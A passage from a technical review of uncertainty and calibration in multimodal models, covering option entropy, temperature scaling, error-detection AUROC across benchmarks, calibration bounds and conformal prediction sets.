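Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the worked example's entropy of 1.19 bits only places its chance of error between 24% and 56%. The top-option probability gives the exact figure, 32%. An entropy in the middle of the scale therefore leaves the error rate quite uncertain.

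Without calibration, the bounds can fail. A model that always puts 99% on a wrong option has an entropy near zero and an error rate of 100%. The Hellman-Raviv bound can therefore be used to test calibration, because a model whose error rate is reliably more than half its average entropy in bits can't be well calibrated. If every question in the ten-question example had two options, the model's top-option probabilities of 0.91 to 0.98 would give an average entropy of 0.22 bits. The bound would then allow an error rate of at most 11%, but the model got 30% wrong. Ten questions are too few to be sure that it is miscalibrated. A later section applies the test to published results.

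### What temperature changes

Dividing all the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax makes the probabilities more equal, while a temperature below 1 makes them less equal. With a temperature of 2, the logits in the worked example become 1.5, 1, 0.25 and −0.5. The probabilities change from 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01 to 0.49, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.07, and the entropy rises from 0.82 to 1.17 nats.

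A is still the most probable option. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest, so using one temperature for all questions can't change the accuracy of a model that picks the top option. It can change calibration a great deal, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe changing the temperature as, in effect, switching to a different language model. Any entropy threshold has to change with the temperature. The entropy in the worked example would be below a threshold of 1 nat at a temperature of 1 and above it at a temperature of 2.

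A single temperature can also change the order of questions by entropy, because entropy rises faster on some questions than on others.

| Option logits | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0.71 nats | 0.88 nats |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.53 nats | 1.11 nats |

The question with two options tied for the lead has the higher entropy at temperature 1, but the other question overtakes it at temperature 2. The other question's three trailing options are only three points behind its leader, so their combined probability rises from 13% to 40%. The tied question's two trailing options are six points behind and remain improbable.

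When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can change their order when they are ranked by entropy or top-option probability, so AUROC can change even though every answer stays the same. Ranking by the gap between the top two logits gives the same order at any temperature, because temperature divides every gap by the same number. On two-option questions, all three scores depend only on that gap, so temperature doesn't change the order.

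### Ambiguity and ignorance

A model may assign 50% to A and 50% to B for two reasons. The image may be too blurred for anyone to tell which is right, or it may be clear to an expert but the model hasn't learned what to look for. Researchers call uncertainty in the question itself aleatoric and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. A sharper image would help in the first case, and a better model or a human expert would help in the second.

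No calculation on the option probabilities alone can distinguish these cases. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Illusion of Certainty* by comparing two possible truths for the same model output. In the first, the true frequencies of the answers equal the model's probabilities, so the model has nothing left to learn. In the second, the right answer is certainly the option the model considers least likely. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. With K options, the least likely one has probability at most 1/K, so the error in the second case is at least ln K. In the worked example it would be 4.38 nats, the surprise of option D. Entropy, top-option probability and margin have the same values under both truths.

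The problem is much smaller when the image and text determine exactly one right answer to each question, as they are meant to in most benchmarks. The model's error is then the surprisal (negative log probability) of the right answer. High entropy guarantees some error because it means that no option, including the right one, has a high probability.

Low entropy gives only a statistical guarantee of accuracy, and its strength depends on how good the model is overall. Suppose 70% of a model's answers have an entropy of at most 0.325 nats, which means the top option has a probability of at least 0.9. When one of these confident answers is wrong, the model has given the right option a probability of at most 0.1, which is a surprise of at least 2.3 nats. If the average surprise over all questions is 0.3 nats, at most 13% of all answers can be both confident and wrong, so at least 81% of the confident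 answers are right. With an average surprise of 1 nat, the guarantee falls to 38%. Calculating the average surprise requires labelled data.

These guarantees don't hold for questions with several right answers. When asked for one component of the fire triangle, a model could reasonably divide its probability almost evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen. Its entropy would be close to the maximum for three answers even though it knew all three. Tomov and colleagues built two sets of such questions, estimated the true answer frequencies from how often facts occur together in text, and tested uncertainty scores on text-only models. The scores were close to random at indicating how far a model's answer distribution was from the true one. Tomov and colleagues grouped free-text answers by meaning rather than using option labels, but the mathematical argument applies to both.

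Ambiguity doesn't always raise the entropy, either. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that language models often pick one reading of an underspecified question and answer it confidently, with lower uncertainty scores than on questions they get wrong. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder for a model to learn. A model's probabilities may therefore be least accurate on questions where several answers are plausible.

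### Information that can separate them

The true probabilities would show how much of the uncertainty is unavoidable, but they are usually available only in simulations. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates short text memos from simulated worlds and leaves out some of the facts that decide the outcome. For one memo about a submitted paper, the exact chance of acceptance is 86%. Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong on 14% of such cases and have an entropy of 0.40 nats. Any average log loss above 0.40 nats on these cases is due to the model's error.

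Two independent answers from people who know the true process can help show whether a model is uncertain because the answer itself varies or because the model lacks knowledge. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, give the example of a model that predicts heads with 50% probability, either because it knows that a coin is fair or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. If the coin is fair, seeing one toss doesn't help to predict the next. If it is picked at random from two coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time, the second toss matches the first 82% of the time. A calibrated model trained on pairs of answers will therefore change its prediction after seeing one answer only if it had something left to learn. Johnson and colleagues trained an image classifier this way on small photographs with labels from many people, and it estimated its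 gaps in knowledge better than several existing methods. The approach needs at least two labels per training image, but most multiple-choice benchmarks have a single answer key.

Asking several models gives only limited information. If four models each put all their probability on a different option, they disagree as much as possible, but Tomov and colleagues point out that their average would be exactly right if all four answers really were equally likely. Averaging one model's probabilities over different option orders, which a later section covers, can reduce its bias toward certain labels, but the result is still a single distribution.

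Another approach, from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), is to generate several clarified versions of a question and compare the model's answers to them. The measure of ambiguity is the entropy of the averaged answer probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate ones. If an image shows two birds and the question is "What is the bird doing?", the model might be certain of A when the question specifies one bird and of B when it specifies the other. The averaged probabilities are then evenly split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the separate entropies are zero, so all the uncertainty counts as ambiguity. If the model is split evenly between A and B for both birds, the difference is zero, and all the uncertainty comes from something other than the choice of bird.

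*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's ignorance can distort this measure. If the model makes the same guess for both birds, the measure misses the ambiguity. If the model's answers change with harmless differences in wording, the measure indicates ambiguity where there is none. The paper's method instead groups the clarified questions by meaning and computes the entropy over those meanings, without answering any of the questions. Across three benchmarks, one of which uses images, it needed much less computation than methods that use answers and identified ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with their 0.61. Both figures are closer to chance than to reliable detection.

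*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate classifier for ambiguous questions improved error prediction, even when the predictor already used every uncertainty score in the study. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the diversity of a model's image captions as a sign of its uncertainty, which helps predict when the model will successfully decline to answer. Telling models to abstain when uncertain worked very well on everyday photographs, but not reliably on classifying galaxies by shape, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to detect their own uncertainty.

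## Benchmark comparisons: are uncertain answers more often wrong?

Multimodal models' uncertain answers tend to be wrong more often than their confident ones. The difference ranges from almost nothing to near-perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones, depending on the model, the questions and the uncertainty score.

Four studies each cover many models. Seifi and colleagues compared uncertainty scores on general benchmarks, and Fazla and colleagues did the same on medical images. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared option probabilities with the confidence that models state in words. Tu and colleagues used average uncertainty to rank models. The main results of all four studies are for scores related to option entropy, not for option entropy itself.

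| Study | Models and questions | Main token-level score | Difference from option entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and colleagues | 12 models, five benchmarks | Highest next-token entropy in the reply | Includes tokens that aren't labels and drops improbable tokens |
| Fazla and colleagues | 12 models, 1,680 medical questions | Negative log-probability of the chosen label | Ignores how the remaining probability is spread |
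| Dang and colleagues | 7 models, six benchmarks | Top-option probability | Uses only the largest of the option probabilities |
| Tu and colleagues | 45 or 47 models, nine benchmarks | Full-vocabulary entropy and negative log-probability | Scores a model on a whole dataset, not a single answer |

### Twelve open models on ScienceQA and MMMU

Seifi and colleagues tested InternVL and Qwen-VL models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, they prompted the models to reply with only an option number. Each model gave its actual answer at temperature 0.1, which makes the output nearly deterministic. It then generated a second answer at temperature 1, used only to measure uncertainty.

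The paper's main figures for short answers combine ScienceQA and MMMU with MM-Vet, whose questions have no answer options. On this group, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 0.1. The best method, kernel language entropy, reached 0.76. It compares the meanings of ten sampled answers and required 11 model runs instead of two. The appendix gives separate results for the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where average accuracy was 84.9% on ScienceQA and 45.8% on MMMU.

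| Uncertainty score | Model runs | AUROC, ScienceQA | AUROC, MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Entropy over the options chosen in ten samples | 11 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Confidence stated as a percentage | 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

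Individual models differed a lot. On MMMU, the AUROC of entropy at temperature 1 was 0.59 for InternVL2-2B and 0.78 for InternVL3.5-38B.

Sampling ten answers added little because most of the answers were the same. On average, the ten samples contained 1.4 different options on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU. The model computes the option probabilities in a single run, so estimating them by repeated sampling is slower.

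To see whether the multiple-choice format was responsible for these results, Seifi and colleagues asked the same questions without the options. Accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but the AUROC of entropy at temperature 1 changed only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. Answer length had a much larger effect, with the AUROC falling from 0.74 to 0.57 when they asked for detailed answers to the MM-Vet questions instead of brief ones. In a long answer, the most uncertain token may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

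### Why temperature made such a difference

Seifi and colleagues attribute the poor results at temperature 0.1 to a distribution so sharp that it has almost no entropy to measure. In the worked example from earlier sections, entropy falls from 0.82 nats at temperature 1 to 0.0005 nats at temperature 0.1.

However, sharpness alone is unlikely to explain an AUROC as low as 0.59. On two-option questions, temperature doesn't change the order of the answers when they are ranked by entropy, so even tiny entropies would rank them just as well.

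Truncation is a more likely cause. The researchers computed entropy over only the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the probability. If one token holds 90% by itself, it is the only one left and the entropy is exactly zero. On a two-option question at temperature 0.1, this happens when the logits differ by at least about 0.22, a difference that would give a split of only 55% to 45% at temperature 1. Most answers would then have zero entropy, and no threshold could separate them.

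At temperature 1, truncation reduces entropy to zero only when one token has at least 90% of the probability. A 91% answer and a 99.9% answer still get the same entropy, so entropy without truncation might do better than 0.79 and 0.72.

The second run is also unnecessary when the answer is a single token. The logits at the first position depend only on the image and the prompt, so an evaluator can take them from the original run, before temperature and truncation, and apply a softmax at temperature 1. If the software has already divided them by 0.1, multiplying them by 0.1 restores them. The evaluator needs the complete logits, because rescaling can't recover tokens that truncation removed. Seifi and colleagues note that rescaling the stored logits can't reproduce a run at temperature 1, because sampling a different token at any step changes all later distributions. That is true of longer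 replies, but a single-token answer has no earlier sampled token.

### Medical images

Fazla and colleagues took questions from the benchmark GMAI-MMBench, 210 for each of eight image types, including MRI, X-ray and histopathology (tissue under a microscope). Each question had two to five options. Each model answered every question ten times in each of up to four option orders, and the majority answer counted as its choice. Accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 47.0%.

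The negative log-probability of the chosen label was the best of the eight uncertainty scores compared, or statistically tied with the best, on 11 of the 12 models. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 across the models, compared with 0.59 for both the entropy of the options chosen in repeated samples and the mean negative log-probability of all the tokens in the reply.

Reading the label token directly does better in these results, but it still isn't a strong error detector. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 for Molmo-7B, which is no better than chance, to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In the same study, accuracy fell sharply when the right option was missing, without a matching rise in uncertainty.

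The scores also worked worst on the image types where the models were least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 69.3% of MRI questions right, and its uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones best on MRI. On endoscopy and histopathology, it got only about a third right, and no score had an AUROC clearly above 0.60. The correlation across image types between accuracy and the label score's AUROC was above 0.7 for eight of the 12 models, but −0.50 for Molmo-7B. Each correlation is based on only eight image types, so the individual values are imprecise.

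Fazla and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is least informative where it would be most useful. Lucky guesses may account for part of this. Suppose a model reliably answers some questions correctly, guesses at random among four options on the rest, and has higher entropy whenever it guesses. With 69% accuracy, its AUROC would be 0.93. With 33% accuracy, two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which have the same entropy as the wrong answers, and its AUROC would be only 0.66. So even entropy that perfectly identified guesses would give a mediocre AUROC on very hard questions. The results on endoscopy and histopathology were even worse, so lucky guesses are probably not the whole explanation.

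Entropy can still help separate right answers from wrong ones when a model's accuracy is low. In the study by Seifi and colleagues, InternVL3.5-2B got only 34.8% of MMMU questions right, but its entropy had an AUROC of 0.78. One possible reason is that some of its replies weren't valid option numbers, which would make them both uncertain and wrong.

The calibration figures from Fazla and colleagues need more caution than their AUROC values. ECE requires a confidence between 0 and 1, but a negative log-probability has no upper limit. For each model and method, they therefore rescaled the scores so that the 99th percentile on 1,000 other questions became 1. If that percentile were 4, a label with 50% probability would have a raw score of 0.69 and a rescaled uncertainty of 0.17, which would count as 83% confidence. The ECE of 0.40 for GPT-4.1-Mini therefore reflects the rescaling as well as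 the model, but the rescaling doesn't affect the AUROC comparison.

### Option probabilities and stated confidence

A model's written output can also include a confidence rating. Dang and colleagues prompted five open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose an option and then give every option a confidence from 0 to 100. They compared the stated confidence in the chosen option with the top-option probability.

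On three of the six benchmarks, the top-option probability ranked answers better for all seven models. MMBench tests general visual understanding, MMStar has harder questions that require the image, and ConBench tests whether a model answers consistently. The table shows average AUROC over the seven models.

| Benchmark | Top-option probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.89 | 0.66 |
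| MMStar | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ConBench | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the largest gaps between top-option probability and stated confidence. On MMBench, its top-option probability had an AUROC of 0.90, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, which means it tended to state slightly more confidence when it was wrong. Models often repeat the same high number, which makes it hard to rank their answers by stated confidence. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, 81% of the confidence statements that their software could read were the maximum value, regardless of whether the answer was right.

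On ScienceQA, the top-option probability had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 for all seven models, while Seifi and colleagues found 0.79 for entropy. The studies used different models, prompts and scores, and possibly different questions, so the gap doesn't show that top-option probability is the better measure.

On MMMU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, several models showed the opposite result. InternVL2.5-4B's top-option probability had an AUROC of 0.32, which means the model usually gave its wrong answers more probability than its right ones. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78. Dang and colleagues attribute such reversals to the difficulty of the questions.

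Some of the unusual values may instead come from errors in processing the answers. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the top-option probability had an AUROC of 0.53 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for the five open models. The paper's precision-recall figures imply an accuracy of about 21% for GPT-4o in this test, compared with 79% for MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model. A mismatch between GPT-4o's labels and the answer key would explain this better than uninformative probabilities would. The benchmarks where the results agree across all seven models are therefore better evidence than the reversals.

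Dang and colleagues used option entropy as one of five inputs to a combined score. The other inputs were the top-option probability, the margin between the top two options, the stated confidence, and the agreement between stated confidence and probability. They fitted the weights on labelled questions. The combined score usually had a lower calibration error, but its effect on ranking was mixed. On MMBench, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.908 with the combined score and 0.913 with the top-option probability. On MMMU-Pro, MiniCPM-V-2.6 had an AUROC of 0.46 with the combined score and 0.58 with stated confidence alone.

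### Answering only some of the questions

In selective answering, a system answers the questions the model is most certain about and sends the rest to a person or another model.

Seifi and colleagues found that entropy at temperature 1 let models answer an average of 49% of questions on their three short-answer benchmarks with an error rate of at most 20%. They put the limit for a perfect ranking at 78%, the average accuracy of 62% divided by 0.8. The real limit is at most about 76%, because the formula gives more than 100% for models that are right more than 80% of the time on ScienceQA.

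The average also hides a large difference between the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Coverage was 95% on ScienceQA, where most models could answer every question and stay within the error limit. On MMMU it was 15%, although a perfect ranking would have allowed 57%.

Coverage can be very low even when AUROC is reasonable. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most accurate model on MMMU, with 61.8% of its answers right, and its entropy at temperature 1 had an AUROC of about 0.70. Yet no entropy threshold kept its error rate within 20%, so its coverage was zero. Coverage was 48% when the model instead judged its own answers true or false. Ties at zero entropy are a likely reason for the difference. If more than a fifth of the tied answers are wrong, even the strictest threshold accepts too many errors.

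A real system also has to choose its threshold before it knows which answers are right. Seifi and colleagues chose one threshold for each model and score, using up to 60 questions from each benchmark. They then measured how often the system accepted a right answer or flagged a wrong one.

| Rule | Correct decisions, ScienceQA | Correct decisions, MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at temperature 1, fixed threshold | 85.7% | 56.1% |
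| Model's judgement of its own answer, fixed threshold | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Accept every answer | 84.9% | 45.8% |
| Flag every answer | 15.1% | 54.2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the models' average accuracy. With a fixed threshold, entropy was barely better than accepting every answer on ScienceQA or flagging every answer on MMMU. Using one threshold for such different benchmarks is a hard test, and a threshold fitted to each would do better. But the result shows that a respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee useful decisions on a new set of questions.

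Seifi and colleagues also combined entropy with an option to decline. They used entropy for answers of up to five words and the model's judgement of its own answer for longer ones. In an extra run, they told the model to reply "unknown" if it could not answer confidently, and flagged every question that got this reply. This raised the AUROC on short answers from 0.76 to 0.81, so the refusals identified some errors that entropy had missed. But coverage at a 20% error rate stayed at 49%, so the better ranking didn't let the models answer more questions at that error rate.

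### Ranking whole models without labels

Someone choosing a model for a new task may have questions but no answer key. Tu and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty on those questions can indicate how accurate it is compared with other models. They used nine visual question-answering benchmarks and 45 or 47 models (the paper gives both numbers).

The paper calculates an uncertainty score for each model over the whole dataset, ranks the models by it, and compares this ranking with the ranking by accuracy. In the paper's opening example, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.92, where 1 would mean they were identical. Scores based on output probabilities were more consistent than choosing the model that did best on an existing benchmark, because a ranking on one benchmark often didn't carry over to another.

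They also measured how similar a model's repeated answers were. On multiple-choice questions, a standard text-similarity measure rated "A" and "B" as nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.998. They had to add the text of the chosen option to each reply before the measure could distinguish different answers.

Uncertainty can rank models by accuracy without identifying which answers a particular model gets wrong. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with an entropy of 0.2 nats on every question, and another is right 60% of the time with an entropy of 0.6 nats on every question. Average entropy ranks the two models correctly, but the AUROC for detecting errors within each model is 0.5 because entropy is the same for right and wrong answers.

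The ranking of the models can also be wrong. Training a model to give sharper probabilities could move it up the ranking without making it more accurate.

### Entropy, top-option probability and the number of options

None of the main results in these studies directly compares option entropy with top-option probability. The closest comparison comes from Seifi and colleagues, who compared token entropy with the negative log-probability of the generated token. When each reply was scored by its highest token value at temperature 1, entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 on ScienceQA and 0.72 on MMMU, while negative log-probability had 0.76 and 0.70.

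This small advantage for entropy may come from how they measured the two scores. The negative log-probability was for the token generated in the second run, which wasn't always the model's actual answer. If a model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, the second run will generate B about three times in ten, and the score will then be much higher even though the model's probabilities are the same. Entropy at the first position doesn't depend on which token the second run generates. The top-option probability doesn't either, so it could do as well as entropy or better.

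Fazla and colleagues found the opposite, with the label's probability ahead of entropy. But they estimated entropy from ten samples per option order and read the label's probability from the model's output, so their comparison doesn't settle the question either.

A benchmark that mixes questions with different numbers of options can also make entropy look more informative than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with 80% accuracy and an entropy of 0.5 nats on each, and 100 nine-option questions with 40% accuracy and an entropy of 1.2 nats on each. Within each group, entropy doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Over all 200 questions, its AUROC is 0.71, because the questions with more options have both higher entropy and more errors. The MMMU questions that Seifi and colleagues used have from two to nine options, so some of the 0.72 they found there could come from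 this effect.

These comparisons show that uncertainty correlates with error on fixed-format questions. They can't show whether a model is uncertain because the image is unclear, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because it favors some answer labels over others. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one feature of a question at a time.

Comparing option entropy with top-option probability would be much simpler, since an evaluator can calculate both from the same stored logits. The comparison should use untruncated option probabilities and report AUROC separately for each number of options. It should also exclude two-option questions, because both scores always rank them in the same order.

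## Calibration against accuracy

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a model is well calibrated. In a study of 18 image-reading models, several had such low entropy and gave so many wrong answers that they can't be well calibrated, if the reported figures are accurate.

### Testing probabilities against outcomes

The quickest test of calibration compares a model's average top-option probability with its accuracy on questions with known answers. If a model gives its answers an average probability of 90% but gets only 60% right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.30. A model can still be poorly calibrated when the two averages match, because it may be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

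Comparing entropy with log loss also tests calibration. A calibrated model's expected log loss equals its entropy, so over many questions the averages of the two should agree. If the log loss is much higher than the entropy, the model is overconfident. In the ten-question example from earlier sections, with two options per question, the average entropy is 0.15 nats but the average log loss is 0.77 nats.

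Good calibration requires high entropy on questions that a model can't answer. If every question has ten options and the right answers are evenly distributed among them, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an entropy of zero and is right about 10% of the time. A calibrated model with the same accuracy would have an entropy near the maximum of 2.30 nats.

### Low entropy with many wrong answers

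Azad and colleagues report accuracy and average entropy on six benchmarks for 16 of their 18 models. They treat lower entropy as better uncertainty quantification, so they conclude that larger models are better calibrated and that the Gemma family leads overall.

Their results on MMMU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, offer a check on this conclusion. The Hellman-Raviv bound, derived in an earlier section, limits a calibrated model's error rate to half its average entropy in bits. Gemma 3 27B was wrong on 73% of the questions, with an average entropy of 0.121. If the unit is nats, that entropy equals 0.175 bits, and a calibrated model with that entropy would be wrong on at most 9% of the questions.

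At higher entropies, the bound 1 − 2^(−H) is stricter. The table uses whichever bound is lower, assuming the entropies are in nats.

| Model on MMMU-Pro | Accuracy | Average entropy | Highest error rate if calibrated | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.0% | 0.105 | 8% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7% | 0.121 | 9% | 73% |
| InternVL3 8B | 30.6% | 1.012 | 64% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 18.7% | 2.107 | 88% | 81% |

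The same calculation shows that Gemma was overconfident. Its average top-option probability was at least 91%, which is at least 65 points above its accuracy. A calibrated model with Gemma's accuracy would have an average entropy of at least 1.32 nats, about 11 times the reported value.

InternVL3 8B's error rate also exceeds its limit, but only by about six percentage points. Its entropy is compatible with an average top-option probability anywhere from 36% to 78%, so it could be slightly or severely overconfident. Qwen 2.5 VL 3B has the highest overall entropy of the 16 models, which makes it the worst by Azad and colleagues' reading. Yet its error rate is within the 67% to 88% range possible for a calibrated model. It may still be miscalibrated, because the bounds can only rule calibration out.

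Of the 16 models, 13 exceed their limits on MMMU-Pro, one of them by only about a point. The two main examples differ more clearly on the easier ScienceQA questions. InternVL3 8B was wrong on 9.6% of them, within its limit of 10.9%, while Gemma 3 27B was wrong on 20.5%, above its limit of 1.7%. Gemma 3 27B exceeds its limit on all six benchmarks.

### Could the reported entropies be wrong?

The paper's entropies could be in nats or bits. The highest value on MMMU-Pro, 2.107, is below the maximum for ten options in either unit (2.30 nats or 3.32 bits), and the values on the other benchmarks are also possible in nats. If the unit is bits, the limits on error rates are stricter. Gemma 3 27B could then be wrong on at most 6% of questions, and all 16 models would exceed their limits. The choice of unit therefore can't explain the gap.

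The source of the probabilities is a more serious concern. The researchers ran models of up to 7 billion parameters on rented or free graphics processors. For mid-sized and large models, they used OpenRouter, a service that provides access to hosted models, whenever it was available. An interface that returns only the most probable tokens can make entropy too low, as an earlier section explained, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers handled answer letters missing from the returned tokens. If many letters were missing, the bound would show that the recorded probabilities were miscalibrated, but Gemma's full probabilities might be better calibrated. Comparing Gemma with a model whose full probabilities were available would also be unfair.

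Missing letters are unlikely to explain the whole mismatch between entropy and accuracy. Gemma 3 4B, which was small enough to run locally, shows the same mismatch. A calibrated model with its average entropy of 0.314 nats would be wrong on at most 23% of MMMU-Pro questions, but Gemma was wrong on 81%.

*The Cost of Reasoning* also found severe overconfidence in a Gemma model, in a separate test on the version of MMMU-Pro that presents each question as an image. When models answered without reasoning first, the ECE of their answer probabilities was 0.58 for the Gemma model and 0.17 for an InternVL3 model. These are probabilities of the answer the model wrote, so the measure is related to option entropy but not identical to it.

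### Building a prediction set

Azad and colleagues' main measure of uncertainty is the size of a model's prediction sets. A method called conformal prediction builds these sets in four steps, here with the aim of including the right answer 90% of the time:

1. Choose a score for how poorly an option fits the question. The LAC score, short for least ambiguous classifier, is one minus the option's probability.
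2. Set aside n questions with known answers, and compute the score of the right answer to each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, it is the 90th score.
4. For each new question, include every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95, so an option needs a probability of at least 5% to be in the set. In the worked example from earlier sections, A, B, C and D have probabilities of 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%, so the set contains A, B and C.

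The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. It requires only that the new question and the calibration questions be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Ye and Wei (2025), in *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models*, set out this condition and the guarantee that follows from it. With 99 calibration questions, the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places put the answer in the prediction set.

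The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system could include the right answer for 98% of biology questions and 82% of radiology questions and still average 90%. The guarantee also does not apply to questions from a different source. When Azad and colleagues chose a threshold on MMMU-Pro and applied it to MMMU or WorldMedQA-V, the sets included the right answer for only 83% of questions. The average over all such transfers was 92.8%, because thresholds from some other benchmarks let in more answer options than necessary.

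Discarding questions can also limit which questions the guarantee covers. Ye and Wei tested eight models, estimating probabilities from 36 sampled answers per question. They first removed every question for which none of the 36 answers was correct. With a permitted error rate of 20% and half the remaining questions used for calibration, the average error rates were 19% on ScienceQA and 18% on MMMU. Someone using the system on new questions couldn't filter them this way without knowing the answers.

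### What the set sizes add

Azad and colleagues' LAC sets support a different conclusion from their entropies. On MMMU-Pro, the sets averaged 8.2 options for Gemma 3 27B and 6.8 for InternVL3 8B. They contained the right answer 89.6% and 89.3% of the time, so comparing their sizes is nearly fair. Choosing nine of ten options at random would include the right answer 90% of the time, so the sets built from Gemma's probabilities were only slightly smaller than random sets with similar coverage.

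Gemma's entropy of 0.121 nats corresponds to about 1.1 equally likely options, while 1.012 nats corresponds to about 2.8, so Gemma looks far more certain by this measure. But it must often have given the right answer a very low probability, so the threshold had to be set to include very improbable options.

The set sizes are also evidence against widespread truncation. If the researchers had recorded missing letters as having zero probability, and the right answer's letter had been missing for well over a tenth of the questions, the LAC threshold would have been 1 and every set would have contained every option. The sets would then have always included the right answer, but for Gemma 3 27B they included it 89.6% of the time.

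Neither set size nor entropy measures calibration. LAC sets depend only on how the option probabilities rank across questions, so halving every probability would leave all the sets unchanged. Small sets therefore show that the probabilities are informative without showing that they are calibrated.

The size of a prediction set also depends on the score. For InternVL3 2B on ScienceQA, LAC sets averaged 1.1 options and contained the right answer 90.9% of the time. Sets built with another score, adaptive prediction sets (APS), averaged 3.0 options and contained the right answer 99.9% of the time. APS adds the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the one being scored. A right answer with 99% probability therefore scores 0.99, almost the same as the least likely option, which scores 1. The resulting threshold is so high that it admits many unnecessary options.

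The paper's third score is the difference between the two highest probabilities. As printed, the formula gives every option in a question the same score, so it can't determine which options belong in the set.

### Do more accurate models have smaller sets?

Azad and colleagues found that more accurate models generally had smaller sets. Across the 16 models' overall averages, accuracy has a correlation of −0.96 with LAC set size but only −0.60 with entropy, although set size and entropy both use the same option probabilities.

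An earlier benchmark, from 2024, led to a different conclusion, that accuracy and uncertainty were not aligned. It applied conformal prediction, in which larger prediction sets indicate greater uncertainty, to ten open models with language components of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Monkey-Chat ranked second in accuracy, at 71%, but had the second-largest sets. MoE-LLaVA-Phi2-2.7B had the fourth-smallest sets despite ranking eighth in accuracy, at 67%.

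Average accuracy and average set size have a correlation of about −0.54. The most accurate model, LLaVA-v1.6-13B, had the smallest sets, and the least accurate, Qwen-VL-Chat, had the largest. Accuracy in this group ranged only from 63% to 73%, compared with 32% to 57% in the later study. When models are this close in accuracy, other differences can easily change their order.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in where they rank the right answer when they are wrong. Suppose both get 70% of questions right. If one usually ranks the right answer second when it makes a mistake, small sets of its top-ranked options will contain most right answers, but if the other usually ranks it last, its sets will have to include nearly every option. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these models because it considers only the top option.

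The 2024 benchmark also used a different measure, the average of the set sizes from LAC and APS, and it added "I don't know" and "None of the above" as options to every question. Either difference could affect some models more than others.

Its calibration results show why set size and calibration need separate tests. Qwen-VL-Chat had the largest sets, averaging 3.07 of six options, but the lowest average ECE, at 3.5%. LLaVA-v1.6-13B's sets averaged 2.36 options, and its ECE was 6.5%. A model that answers relatively few questions correctly can still be well calibrated if it assigns suitably modest probabilities to its answers.

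### Calibration before and after image training

In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and confidence from option logits before and after fine-tuning. The first stage of training for the two LLaVA models connects an image encoder to a language model, and the second trains the combined system to follow instructions about images. The table gives the MMBench results.

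| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, first stage | 54.2% | 44.8% | 0.118 |
| LLaVA-7B, second stage | 74.1% | 75.7% | 0.075 |
| LLaVA-13B, first stage | 63.6% | 42.3% | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-13B, second stage | 74.1% | 83.6% | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.2% | 60.4% | 0.137 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 76.2% | 75.5% | 0.079 |

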